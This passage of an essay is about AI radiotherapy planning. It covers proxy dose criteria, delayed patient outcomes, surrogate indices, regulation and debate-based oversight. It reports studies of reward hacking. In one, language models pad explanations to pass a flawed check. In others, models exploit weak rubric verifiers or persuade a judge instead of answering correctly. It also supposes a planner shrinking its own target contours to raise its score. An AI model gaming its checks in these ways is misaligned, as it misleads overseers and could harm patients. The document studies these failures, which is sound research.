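Nearly all of the gain came from organs at risk. The share of plans that exceeded the right parotid's dose limit fell from 54% to 35%, with smaller falls for the left parotid and the larynx. The share that underdosed the high-dose target rose from 48.3% to 50.2%, or 11 more plans out of 600. That increase is too small to mean much, but it occurred even though the agent had raised this target's weight in 96% of cases.

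Two of the twelve weights protect the tissue just around the targets and the back of the neck, neither of which has a criterion. The agent ended with a lower weight on the first in 65% of cases and on the second in 74%. A lower weight allows more dose into a region but doesn't prove that more arrived. Training an optimiser only on *J* rewards it for allowing more dose into these regions if that improves *J*.

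The fast verifier was less accurate on the agent's own proposals than in testing. Its estimates were off by an average of 0.216 Gy on ten patients set aside for validation, and by 0.358 Gy, about two-thirds more, on the proposals that the agent sent for a full run. It still predicted correctly in 82% of cases whether a proposal would beat the untuned plan.

Optimisation probably caused some of the increase, because the agent seeks out weights that look promising, and these can differ from the evenly spread weights used to train the verifier. But the patients were different too, and Miao and colleagues had used the validation patients to choose the verifier's settings, which makes the lower figure too optimistic. The average size of the errors also doesn't show whether the verifier was too generous, as it would be if the agent were exploiting it.

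In any case, the verifier can't approve a bad plan by itself, because the software chooses the final plan from the full runs.

### Plans that pass without being good

A plan can meet its organ limits and still be poor, most simply by having a hot spot in tissue that no one has outlined. *PlanAct* (Guo, Kunkyab and colleagues, 2025) reports such hot spots among plans for 56 lung cancer patients in New York. The team started with RapidPlan, which predicts achievable dose-volume histograms from earlier plans and passes them to the optimiser as goals. Eighteen of the resulting plans missed at least one of the clinic's criteria, mostly because of the lung dose or high doses outside the target. Plans from RapidPlan models that put organ sparing first tend to need extra work to remove these hot spots.

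The clinic noticed because it has a limit on the maximum dose anywhere in the body. RadOncGym's list has no such limit, so a hot spot in the neck muscles would not count against a plan.

Guo and colleagues then corrected the plans with a set of scripts called PlanAct. A human planner chose a script for each problem, such as a hot spot or an overdosed organ, and repeated this up to ten times. Afterwards 55 of the 56 plans met every criterion, compared with 46 of the plans that doctors had approved for treatment. The lungs received a lower dose than in the RapidPlan versions, but the oesophagus received a higher mean dose and the spinal cord a higher maximum dose.

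The corrected plans may also be more complex, with more variation in intensity across each beam, which can make the dose harder to deliver accurately. Guo and colleagues also did not evaluate how much of the lung received at least 5 Gy, a measure of how widely low doses spread, because the clinic has no limit for it. This measure would have been useful because the scripts removed hot spots partly by spreading dose into the surrounding tissue. The plans may be good, but meeting all the criteria isn't enough to show that they are.

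None of the AI planning studies described here reports that a patient was harmed because a planner exploited its score. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any of them followed patients after treatment.

### Experiments with a known true score

This problem is much easier to study when researchers can calculate the true score at once and hide it from the system. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a small language model that had to explain decisions made by security rules. Each rule set allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A computer can work through all 124,416 possible requests and determine exactly which features a decision depended on. The true score is highest when the model cites all of those features and no others.

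They then trained the model on flawed versions of this check. One, the sufficiency check, asked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Suppose a decision depends on three features:

| Explanation | True score | Sufficiency check |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the three real reasons | 1.00 | Full marks |
| Cites two of the three | 0.80 | Less than full marks |
| Cites all three and five irrelevant features | 0.55 | Full marks |

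The model learned to pad its explanations, which the sufficiency check can't detect. By the end of training, the explanations averaged 0.940 on that check, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In a second run, the true score ended at 0.639. Training on the exact check for the same number of steps raised the true score to 0.87, so the model could have learned the task.

Other versions of the check contained random errors. With a 5% error rate for each feature, the model still improved, to 0.821. With rates of 15% and 30%, it ended at about 0.66 and 0.64, below its starting point and no better than with the sufficiency check. This decline means the noise did more than dilute the learning signal, which is the only effect Arunkumar and colleagues attribute to it.

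The clearer difference is in what the developers would have seen. At 30% noise, the check scored the explanations at 0.46 late in training, well below their true score, so anyone watching would have suspected trouble. With the sufficiency check, developers would have seen near-perfect results while the explanations got worse.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten further runs with different models and software. All ten did worse than training on the exact check, seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the loss was between 0.02 and 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. All the models were small, with about 4 billion parameters.

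Dose criteria are more like the sufficiency check than the noisy check. Their measurements are exact, but they don't detect dose in the wrong place, just as the sufficiency check doesn't detect padding.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a more familiar kind of checklist in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and a second model, the verifier, decided which items an answer satisfied. Three stronger AI models then judged the same answers. These judges are a better reference than the verifier, but they can be wrong, so the true score isn't known, unlike in the security experiment.

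A weak verifier increasingly gave the model credit it didn't deserve. On medical questions, all three judges rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% by the end. As Goodhart's law predicts, the model's answers on a separate medical test improved until step 200 of training, then lost a quarter of that improvement by step 450.

A strong verifier mostly fixed this, and the rejected share stayed at 15% to 21%. But the answers still got worse in ways the rubrics didn't cover. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and 9% was on things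 to get right or avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this imbalance caused the decline, though they haven't tested this by changing the rubrics.

The result with the strong verifier matters more for radiotherapy, because software applies dose criteria without errors of judgement. A better verifier wouldn't reduce the remaining risk, which comes from what the list of criteria leaves out.

### What holds a planner back

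A language model can add any number of irrelevant sentences to its output, but a radiotherapy planner has to work with real beams, so dose that leaves the parotid has to go somewhere a beam can reach. RadOncGym also caps the intensity of each beamlet and the complexity of the whole plan, and allows no more than 82 Gy at any point in the outlined structures. The agent can't choose the beams and can only set twelve weights, each between 0.25 and 4.

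Dose mimicking restricts it further. For each set of weights, the optimiser minimises

$$\sum_j w_j\left[\max(\phi_j - r_j,\, 0) - 10^{-5}\max(r_j - \phi_j,\, 0)\right]$$

where *φ<sub>j</sub>* is some measure of the plan's dose, such as the mean dose to the larynx, *r<sub>j</sub>* is the value in the AI's predicted dose, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight. For targets, some of the measures count underdose, so that a higher value is always worse. Being 1 Gy worse than the prediction costs 100,000 times as much as being 1 Gy better earns. Because the prediction reflects earlier plans, the optimiser stays close to what clinics have done before. The weights only decide where it departs from that when it can't match everything.

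There is some evidence that this works. Miao and colleagues compared every final plan with the expert's dose for the same patient, which the agent never saw. Plans made with all weights at 1 differed from the expert's dose by about 3.4 Gy on average, and the agent's plans were 0.22 Gy closer. If the agent had met the criteria by putting large amounts of dose in odd places, the difference should have grown.

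Between the second and third full runs, *J* kept improving while the gain in similarity fell from 0.232 to 0.220 Gy, which could be the start of a Goodhart effect. But with 16 full runs the gain was 0.223 Gy, so more searching didn't reduce it further. Similarity to an expert plan is itself a proxy, though unlike the ten criteria it covers the whole dose.

Without such an anchor, an optimiser can end up far from normal practice. Ghislain and colleagues' system arrived at about half the usual dose for head-and-neck cancer.

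The anchor has weaknesses too. The optimiser compares summaries for each structure, such as the mean and maximum dose, so it can move dose around freely inside an organ. Neither the calculation nor the 82 Gy cap covers tissue outside the outlined structures and a few zones around them. Staying close to past plans also preserves their mistakes, and the tiny reward for beating the prediction puts little pressure on the optimiser to improve on those plans.

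Physics and dose mimicking both take the contours as given, so neither protects against a planner that controls the contours. A system that drew its own target and was rewarded for coverage could raise its score by drawing a smaller target. The predicted dose would shrink along with the target, and the plan would pass. The automated targets in Heidelberg were also smaller than the doctors', but nothing in that study suggests that a reward for coverage was the cause.

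## Learning from outcomes that arrive late

A planner trained on dose criteria gets no feedback on how its patients fared. The long wait for outcomes, which is the usual explanation, is only one of four obstacles to training on them, and often not the worst. Researchers can assess a dry mouth after about a year, and clinics have used computer-optimised plans for decades, so many outcomes have already occurred.

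### Time, size, attribution and missing patients

The waiting time depends on the outcome. Most recurrences appear within three years, while a cancer caused by the radiation may take twenty. Old records shorten the wait, since most of it has already passed for a patient treated in 2010.

Small effects are a separate problem from delay. Two competent plans for the same patient usually differ by a few grays in a few organs, which might change the risk of a complication by two or three percentage points. Chance alone produces bigger differences between groups of several hundred patients, no matter how long they are followed.

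It is hard to attribute an outcome to the plan because surgery, drugs, smoking, tumour biology and daily positioning also affect it. For example, a parotid gland might fail after receiving 26 Gy when another plan would have given it 24 Gy. On the Michigan and Utrecht curve, the risk of failure is 19.2% at 26 Gy and 16.0% at 24 Gy. If the extra dose never protects a gland, it causes only 3.2 of every 19.2 failures, or one in six. The other five would have happened anyway, and no examination can distinguish them from the one the extra dose caused. An oncologist therefore can't learn much about plans like these from a single patient's outcome.

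Finally, some patients drop out of follow-up because they move, die of something else or stop filling in questionnaires. If a clinic reaches 70% of its patients after five years and 20% of those have trouble swallowing, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% (if none of the missing patients have trouble) to 44% (if they all do). The extremes are unlikely, but if losses differ slightly between two groups, that could easily hide a three-point effect. Deaths can also distort the comparison in a subtler way, because a planner that cures more people leaves more of them alive to develop late damage, so a simple count of late complications can make it look worse.

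### Telling 19% from 16%

The number of patients needed in each arm of a trial is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two complication rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance (the power) of detecting the difference. With rates of 19.2% and 16.0%, *n* is about 2,200, so the trial needs 4,400 patients. If a quarter of them drop out, it has to enrol nearly 5,900.

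The sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the trial, to more than 9,000 patients per arm. A hospital that treats 200 suitable patients a year would need 22 years to enrol the original 4,400. For dry mouth, the one-year wait for results is short compared with the time needed for enrolment. Researchers could enrol fewer patients by measuring saliva flow on a continuous scale instead of counting failed glands, but they would then have to work out how much a given loss of flow matters to a patient.

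### Judging software after its replacement

Software changes faster than outcomes arrive. If a developer released version 1 of a planner in January 2027 and a new version every January after that, the patients treated with version 1 would reach three years of follow-up during 2030, when clinics would be using version 4. They would reach five years during 2032, when clinics would be on version 6. A trial of version 1 would also have to enrol all 4,400 patients within a year, before the next release.

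Outcomes from an older version's plans can also be informative about a newer version, because tissue responds to the dose, whichever version chose the beams. A clinic that has kept the scans, contours and delivered doses can run version 4 on patients treated in 2027 and see within hours how its plans differ from the ones used. If the doses barely differ, the old outcomes are good evidence about version 4. If they do differ, a dose-response model fitted to patients from every version can still estimate the effect on outcomes, as long as version 4 doesn't send dose somewhere that earlier versions never did.

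Daily replanning makes the records harder to use. Before each session, the machine scans the patient, AI redraws the organs, and software makes a new plan while the patient lies on the couch. The review *Development of CBCT-Guided Online Adaptive Radiotherapy* (Shirai, Kishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinics choose the new plan over the original in about 90% to 95% of sessions. Over 35 sessions, a patient would receive more than 30 different plans and have one outcome. To learn from that outcome, the clinic has to add up the doses from all the sessions on anatomy that kept changing. The review covered 127 studies, but only 12 were clinical studies of patient outcomes that qualified for its quality assessment. One of the 12 was randomised, and follow-up was mostly short.

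### The surrogate index

Economists face the same problem when they want to know how a training programme affects earnings ten years later. In 2019 Susan Athey and three colleagues proposed combining many early measures into a single prediction of the late outcome, which they called a surrogate index. The method needs historical data that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and a new experiment in which only the early measures are known so far.

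The researcher first fits a model to the historical data:

$$\tilde{Y} = E_H[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

*Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the set of early measures, *X* is the person's characteristics at the start, and *E<sub>H</sub>* is the average in the historical data. The researcher then applies the model to everyone in the experiment. The difference between the groups' average predictions is an estimate of the treatment's long-term effect.

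It is a valid estimate if three assumptions hold:

1. In the experiment, chance decides who gets which treatment, at least among people with the same *X*, and everyone has some chance of getting each.
2. For people with the same *S* and *X*, the treatment makes no further difference to *Y*.
3. The relationship between *S*, *X* and *Y* is the same in the experiment as in the historical data.

The second assumption resembles Prentice's fourth condition, but it is easier to meet with several measures than with one, because a treatment may work in several ways.

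A new treatment can break the second and third assumptions. In old records, patients whose mouths were only mildly sore at the end of treatment later swallowed well, perhaps because their throats had received little dose. If a clinic introduces a gel that soothes the mouth, its patients will report less soreness and the index will predict better swallowing, even though their throat muscles received as much dose as before. An AI planner could make swallowing worse while the index predicted improvement, if it spared the lining of the mouth by sending more dose through those muscles.

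Later treatments cause another error. Battocchi, Dillon and colleagues (2021) worked it out in *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* for a company that invests in its customers. Suppose one unit of investment raises a customer's purchases by 1 this year and by 0.5 next year, a total of 1.5. If the company then invests a further 0.4 in customers whose purchases are growing, the historical data show an increase of 1.9, and the index credits all of it to the first investment.

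In medicine the error is often in the opposite direction, because doctors step in when the early signs are bad. A man whose blood test suggests that his prostate cancer is returning may get hormone treatment, which holds the cancer back. The old records then make a bad test result look less dangerous than it would be without the hormones, so the index undervalues a plan that prevents bad results. The lower value may still be the relevant one if doctors will keep giving the same rescue treatment. To isolate the effect of the first treatment, Battocchi and colleagues estimate how much the later treatments contributed and subtract it before fitting the index, which works only if someone recorded those treatments.

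### A test on newspaper subscribers

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) used the index to choose which digital subscribers to *The Boston Globe* should receive a discount. The discount cut the price from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks. A discount loses money at first and pays off only if it keeps a subscriber who would otherwise have left.

Their first experiment covered about 45,000 subscribers in August 2018, of whom 806 received the discount. They assigned it at random, with a higher probability for those who seemed likely to cancel. They used early measures, namely six months of revenue and the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website, to predict long-term revenue and learn a rule for whom to target. After 18 months, they could compare this rule with one learned from the actual 18-month revenue.

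The rule based on the index earned $8 less per subscriber than the rule based on real outcomes, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules agreed on 72% of subscribers. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than offering nobody a discount. The index failed when it used only the first month, probably because the eight-week discount hadn't ended and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

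This is good evidence that a well-chosen index can beat a crude early measure. The paper's headline gain of $4–5 million over three years is weaker evidence, since it comes from the index's own predictions. The task was also easier than predicting five-year radiotherapy results from side effects at three months. Six months is a third of 18 months, and the revenue from those six months is part of the outcome, whereas three months is only 5% of five years, and the side effects seen by then aren't part of the five-year result.

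### Would the assumptions hold for radiotherapy?

Doctors usually choose each patient's plan, and they choose differently for patients with difficult tumours. A trial can fix this by assigning plans at random, so the first assumption is the easiest to satisfy.

The second is much harder. A newspaper records most of what a subscriber does with the subscription, and a discount probably can't affect revenue in 2021 without affecting behaviour first, but radiation can damage a coronary artery without causing symptoms for ten years. Adding the full dose distribution to the early measures would help, because most of a plan's effects must come through the dose. But the historical data would have to include enough patients with different doses to each region, and a model fitted to them would have the same confounding as the NTCP curves.

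The third assumption is less likely to hold the later the outcome arrives. To learn what predicts a ten-year result, researchers need data on patients treated at least ten years ago, with the machines, drugs and scans of that time. The *Globe*, by contrast, could use data on subscribers from 2015 to 2018 to make predictions about its 2018 subscribers.

Choosing between options is easier than measuring their effects. Yang, Eckles and colleagues show that the index can be wrong about the size of every effect and still lead to the best choice, as long as it ranks the options correctly for each person. This helps when one plan is much better. But the true difference between two good plans is close to zero, so a small bias can reverse their ranking.

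### Early signals from patients

**Acute side effects** are the earliest signal, and they sometimes lead to late damage when severe injury to the lining of the mouth or bowel fails to heal. But tissues that react early respond to the dose per session much as tumours do. The two schedules for the tongue tumour, 35 sessions of 2 Gy and 15 of 4 Gy, should therefore cause similar acute effects, apart from the effect of finishing sooner. Nothing in the first months would reveal that the 4 Gy schedule does more harm to late-reacting tissue. A large early difference between treatments can also fade, as the advantage of protons did in TORPEdO.

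**PSA**, or prostate-specific antigen, is a protein that doctors measure with a blood test. It usually falls after radiotherapy, and a later rise of 2 nanograms per millilitre above its lowest level is the standard sign that treatment has failed. This rise often comes years before any symptom. It is a much poorer guide to survival than to treatment failure, partly because many older men with a rising PSA die of something else. ICECaP, an international group that pools prostate cancer trials, reported in 2020 that a measure of failure based partly on PSA was not a valid surrogate for survival after radiotherapy. The group had earlier found that survival without distant spread was a strong surrogate, but this takes years to observe. PSA also does not show damage to the bladder or rectum.

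Imaging can show within months whether a tumour has responded. The British PET-NECK trial of 564 patients with head-and-neck cancer compared routine neck surgery after chemoradiotherapy with a scan at 12 weeks, followed by surgery only if the scan suggested remaining cancer. Survival was similar in both groups, and most patients in the scan group avoided the operation. A clear scan is therefore useful evidence that the treatment worked in the neck.

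AI may extract more from such images. In their review *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues (2026) report that models based on MRI separated complete from incomplete responses in cervical cancer with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.86. Another system, CerviPro, uses CT scans taken before and after treatment to predict survival without recurrence. Most of this work used data from past patients, often from one hospital. The review found no well-established models for side effects in these cancers.

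**Patients' own reports** are the closest of these to what matters, because the severity of a dry mouth depends largely on how dry it feels, but early reports can mislead. Salivary glands can keep recovering for about two years, so a report at three months may overstate the lasting harm, while swallowing can get worse years later as tissue scars. The sickest patients are also the most likely to stop answering.

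Patients' reports of dry mouth and difficulty swallowing after one or two years are probably the most practical measure for comparing planners. By then, these symptoms are outcomes in their own right more than surrogates. Recurrence and the rarer late harms need longer follow-up.

### Databases that link dose to outcome

Oncospace shows how hard it is to turn a database into a planner that uses outcomes. Physicists at Johns Hopkins University began discussing it in 2007 with Alex Szalay, who had helped build a large public database of stars and galaxies. They wanted to combine data on patients' dose distributions and later health to study how dose affected health. Todd McNutt, the project's co-founder, said in an interview sponsored by the software's vendor (Freeman, 2026) that the data also turned out to be good for predicting the dose a planner could achieve for a given anatomy.

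That prediction became the product now sold as Plan AI. According to Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence*, a summary of US regulatory files, the company trained its models on Johns Hopkins plans from 2008 to 2019 and tested them against past clinical plans. The models predict both the average dose and the lowest achievable dose, and push the optimiser towards the lowest. Nineteen years after those first discussions, the commercial software still targets dose rather than patient outcomes. Research on how dose patterns affect patients continues at Johns Hopkins, where McNutt describes it as "still in discovery mode".

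The Dutch system for allocating proton therapy comes closer to learning from outcomes. It selects patients by how much models predict protons would reduce their complications, and the Dutch proton centres collect outcomes in a shared registry, ProTRAIT. Researchers can then check whether patients had as few complications as the models predicted, and refit the models if not.

The selection rule limits what can be learned from outcomes. Patients with a predicted benefit of 25 percentage points almost always get protons, so the model has to estimate how they would have done with X-rays. Near the cut-off, patients who are otherwise much alike get different treatments. Someone with a predicted benefit of 9 points for a moderate complication gets X-rays, and someone with 11 gets protons. Comparing such patients would test the effect of protons fairly well, but few patients fall that close to the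 cut-off.

### Introducing a planner by lottery

A hospital that is going to adopt a new planner anyway could let chance decide which patients get it first. For each new patient, the old and new programs both draft a plan, one is chosen at random, and the oncologist reviews it as usual. This adds little work, because the second draft takes minutes. A network of 20 hospitals with 200 suitable patients each per year could enrol 4,400 people in about 13 months and have the one-year results about a year later.

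The analysis has to count patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the oncologist rejects the draft and uses the other plan. Otherwise the most difficult cases might end up in one group. Heavy editing would make the two groups' plans more alike and reduce the difference in outcomes, which is the correct result if clinics will edit the drafts as heavily in future.

Randomising whole hospitals is simpler to organise and stops planners from copying the new software's tricks in the comparison group. But patients at one hospital resemble each other, so each adds less information. In a trial that assigns half the hospitals to each planner, the required number of patients grows by a factor of

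$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 200 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 2.99, and 4,400 patients become about 13,000. Hospitals can recover much of this loss by using both planners in turn, with chance deciding the order, though they then have to allow for other changes over time.

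### What regulators ask for

Regulators could require such trials, but developers don't need them to get clearance in the US. Most planning software reaches the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

On 18 June the FDA (2026) cleared RadOncAI, which predicts a dose distribution for head-and-neck patients. Its maker, InformAI, compared the predictions with the manual plans of 500 past patients. Target doses had to be within 3 Gy of the manual plans on average, and organ doses no more than 3 Gy higher. The software passed all 30 tests. Three oncologists reviewed 50 cases and found them all acceptable, but the evidence did not include the patients' outcomes.

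A margin of 3 Gy isn't trivial, since raising the dose to a parotid gland from 26 Gy to 29 Gy increases the predicted risk from 19% to 25%. The product that RadOncAI had to match, an earlier version of Oncospace, had passed with a margin of 8 Gy on 19 head-and-neck plans. An increase of that size, from 26 Gy to 34 Gy, would raise the predicted risk to 36%. RadOncAI did far better than its margin required, with lower average doses than the manual plans on 20 of the 21 organ measures. But the dose that covers 95% of the high-dose target was also 1.3 Gy lower on average, so some of the reduction in organ doses may have come from treating the target slightly less.

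The FDA (2025) had earlier cleared Dose+, a dose predictor for prostate cancer, on similar evidence. The criteria were organ doses within 10 Gy of those in conventional plans, target coverage that was no worse, and at least 20% fewer rounds of optimisation.

After a device is released, the letters require the company to keep a quality system, correct faults and report adverse events linked to the device. They don't require anyone to follow patients for years. Adverse event reports work well when a machine burns a patient, but a recurrence four years later looks like ordinary cancer, as it did in North Staffordshire, so a doctor has no reason to report it.

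The FDA has also made updates easier. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company can describe in advance the changes it plans to make to an AI product and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company needs no new submission for each change. The company can then fix faults quickly, but each version may also be in use for less time.

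The European Union asks for more clinical evidence, at least on paper. Its Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation before release. Afterwards, the manufacturer must monitor the product and either keep collecting clinical data or justify not doing so. The regulation doesn't set a length of follow-up for planning software, so the manufacturer's follow-up plan largely determines whether anyone counts late outcomes.

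The EU's AI Act will add duties, including monitoring a system's performance throughout its life. AI medical devices fall into the Act's high-risk class (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They now apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, briefing updated this October). The details may change again, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework for medical AI.

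### Training on events that have already happened

Some AI systems learn directly from real-world outcomes. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to forecast news events. They gave the model only news articles from before a chosen past date, and it estimated probabilities for yes-or-no questions about what would happen in the days or weeks after that date. A second AI model, with access to later news, determined what had happened.

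The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the true result. A forecast of 80% receives −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. A forecaster gets the highest reward on average by reporting its actual estimate, so exaggerating its confidence lowers its average reward.

For each question the model made four forecasts, and training favoured those that beat the average of the four. If the event happened, the scores might look like this:

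| Forecast | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.37 |
| 70% | −0.36 | +0.12 |
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.04 |
| 40% | −0.92 | −0.44 |

Qwen3-32B, an open model, was trained on 5,120 questions from July 2024 to January 2025 and tested on later ones. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. After training, it also beat a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

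The method avoids the wait by using events that are already over, and a hospital could do much the same with old records. It could take each patient's file as it stood on the last day of treatment and train a model to predict the result five years later. The newest usable records would be from patients who finished treatment five years ago, whereas the news questions resolved within weeks. Still, the model could usefully forecast how patients will fare after the treatment they had.

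It would not produce a planner in the same way. In the table, all four forecasts can be scored against one event, because it would have happened whatever the model predicted. If a planner drafts four plans for a patient, the clinic delivers one, and only that plan can be scored against the patient's outcome. The other three would have led to different outcomes, which nobody can observe.

Randomisation recovers part of the missing information, but only for groups of patients. If a clinic assigns plan B at random to one patient in four and records those odds, it can estimate how all its patients would have done with plan B by giving each plan B patient a weight of four. The rarer a plan was, the more the estimate depends on a few patients, and weighting cannot help with a kind of plan that the clinic never used.

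## Designing rewards and oversight when the truth comes late

Because outcomes can teach a planner so little, most of its training has to rely on scores that are available at planning time. The argument against relying on those scores alone has four premises:

1. A fast check shows that a plan meets a specification, such as a list of dose criteria.
2. Researchers estimated the link between that specification and patients' outcomes from plans that people made.
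3. A strong optimiser finds plans unlike those.
4. Outcomes arrive too late to correct the optimiser before it has affected many patients.

If all four are true, a reward built only on the fast check is not enough to make a planner good for patients.

### How strong the premises are

Passing a check almost certainly shows only that a plan meets its specification. In practice it often shows less than that, because the check assumes the contours are correct, and hospitals' own measurements missed most of the deliveries that failed IROC's phantom test.

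Dose-response estimates drawn from human-made plans apply equally well to an AI plan if it delivers a familiar dose distribution, because tissue responds to the dose regardless of whether a person or an AI chose the beams. Some of these estimates, such as those for heart disease, are equally poor for human and AI plans.

The claim that optimisers leave the familiar range is the weakest of the four for today's planners. Dose mimicking kept RadOncGym's agent close to the experts' dose. A system that chose the contours, the beams and the dose per session would have far more freedom, and Ghislain and colleagues' simulated system departed far from normal practice even though it chose only the daily dose. Unfamiliar plans can be better or worse than usual practice. Sparing the throat muscles in DARS helped patients, while raising the lung dose to 74 Gy shortened lives. Outside the familiar range,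 the fast check is no longer good evidence of whether a plan will help or harm patients.

Whether outcomes arrive too late depends on the outcome. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies a controller that keeps adjusting an AI system in response to its losses, and proves that late feedback does only temporary damage. With a target loss of α, the average loss after *t* decisions is at most

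$$\alpha + \frac{c + D}{t+1}$$

where *c* depends on the controller's settings and *D* is the longest delay, counted in decisions. The delay's contribution shrinks towards zero, which sounds reassuring, but in a clinic *D* is a number of patients. Suppose a hospital network treats 4,000 patients a year and scores each loss from 0 to 1. For dry mouth after one year, *D* is 4,000, so after ten years the delay adds at most 0.10 to the average loss. For an outcome at five years, *D* is 20,000 and the delay could still add 0.50. Getting that below 0.05 would take a century. This is a worst-case bound and real performance could be much better, but for late outcomes the guarantee is useless.

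Late results also complicate monitoring. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that they don't invalidate its monitoring guarantee if the length of the delay is unrelated to the result. In radiotherapy the two are related, because a clinic can learn of a recurrence at eight months but must wait five years to learn that a patient has gone five years without one. Standard survival statistics correct for this, but not for patients who stop attending follow-up because they are ill.

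The argument is strong for recurrence, heart disease and second cancers, and for planners with more freedom than today's. It is much weaker for dry mouth and for planners that imitate past plans.

### Hard to judge, or not yet knowable

Work on scalable oversight usually starts from AI outputs that are too long, technical or subtle for a person to judge. A radiotherapy plan can be hard to judge for those reasons, but some of the relevant facts also don't exist yet. One way to separate the two problems is to imagine the best possible expert, with unlimited time and all the data available today. If that expert could answer a question about the plan, the question is only hard to judge; otherwise, the answer is not yet knowable.

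| Question about a plan | What could answer it today |
|---|---|
| Does the target leave out visible tumour? | A careful expert |
| Does much dose go to a region that no criterion covers? | The calculated dose, if someone looks |
| Does an extra gray to the heart raise coronary risk by 0% or by 19%? | Nothing, until there are better data |
| Will this patient swallow normally in five years? | Nothing, until then |

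A very long mathematical proof can be extremely hard for a person to judge, but all the information needed to judge it is already available. How well a patient will swallow after radiotherapy can't be known until later. The imaginary expert could still give the best available probability beforehand, though that estimate would be hard to judge because it has to be worked out from conflicting studies. Better oversight can therefore improve the forecast, but the patient's outcome still has to be observed.

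Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a field with both problems in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research used to decide whether the next, more capable AI is safe to release. Reviewers may misjudge what an experiment implies. They also have to decide before they know how the new system behaves with real power, because giving it that power to find out would be unsafe.

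### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its flaw.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems in this way. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies the reward.) Each round had four steps:

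1. The model wrote a solution.
2. The same model, with different instructions, wrote a short critique arguing against it.
3. A weaker model, which never changed during training, read both and voted eight times on whether the answer was right.
4. The solution earned the share of votes in its favour, and the critique earned the rest. With six votes out of eight, that is 0.75 and 0.25.

The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Without the critique, the model learned to persuade the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With the critique, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when they trained the model on the right answers. The critique closed 45% of the gap between those two results. The two-point gain is small, but it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critique, because a developer who doesn't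 have the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

In early runs of the game with no word limit, the critiques grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but leaves less room for a complicated objection.

Results with human judges are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science. About half started with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI adviser argue for one of the statements didn't help. The percentages suggest the debate group had about 92 judges, so 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2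 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Style can also sway people. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories, and rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, padding, fallacies or a misleading first impression. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. They used only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win selects for persuasive tricks in much the same way.

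In a debate over the parotid-sparing plans in the PARSPORT trial, an AI critic could have pointed out that they sent much more dose than usual to the back of the skull. Anyone could have calculated this from the plans before treatment. But if the two sides had then argued about whether this dose would make patients tired, neither would have had a result to cite yet.

### Critique by a second AI

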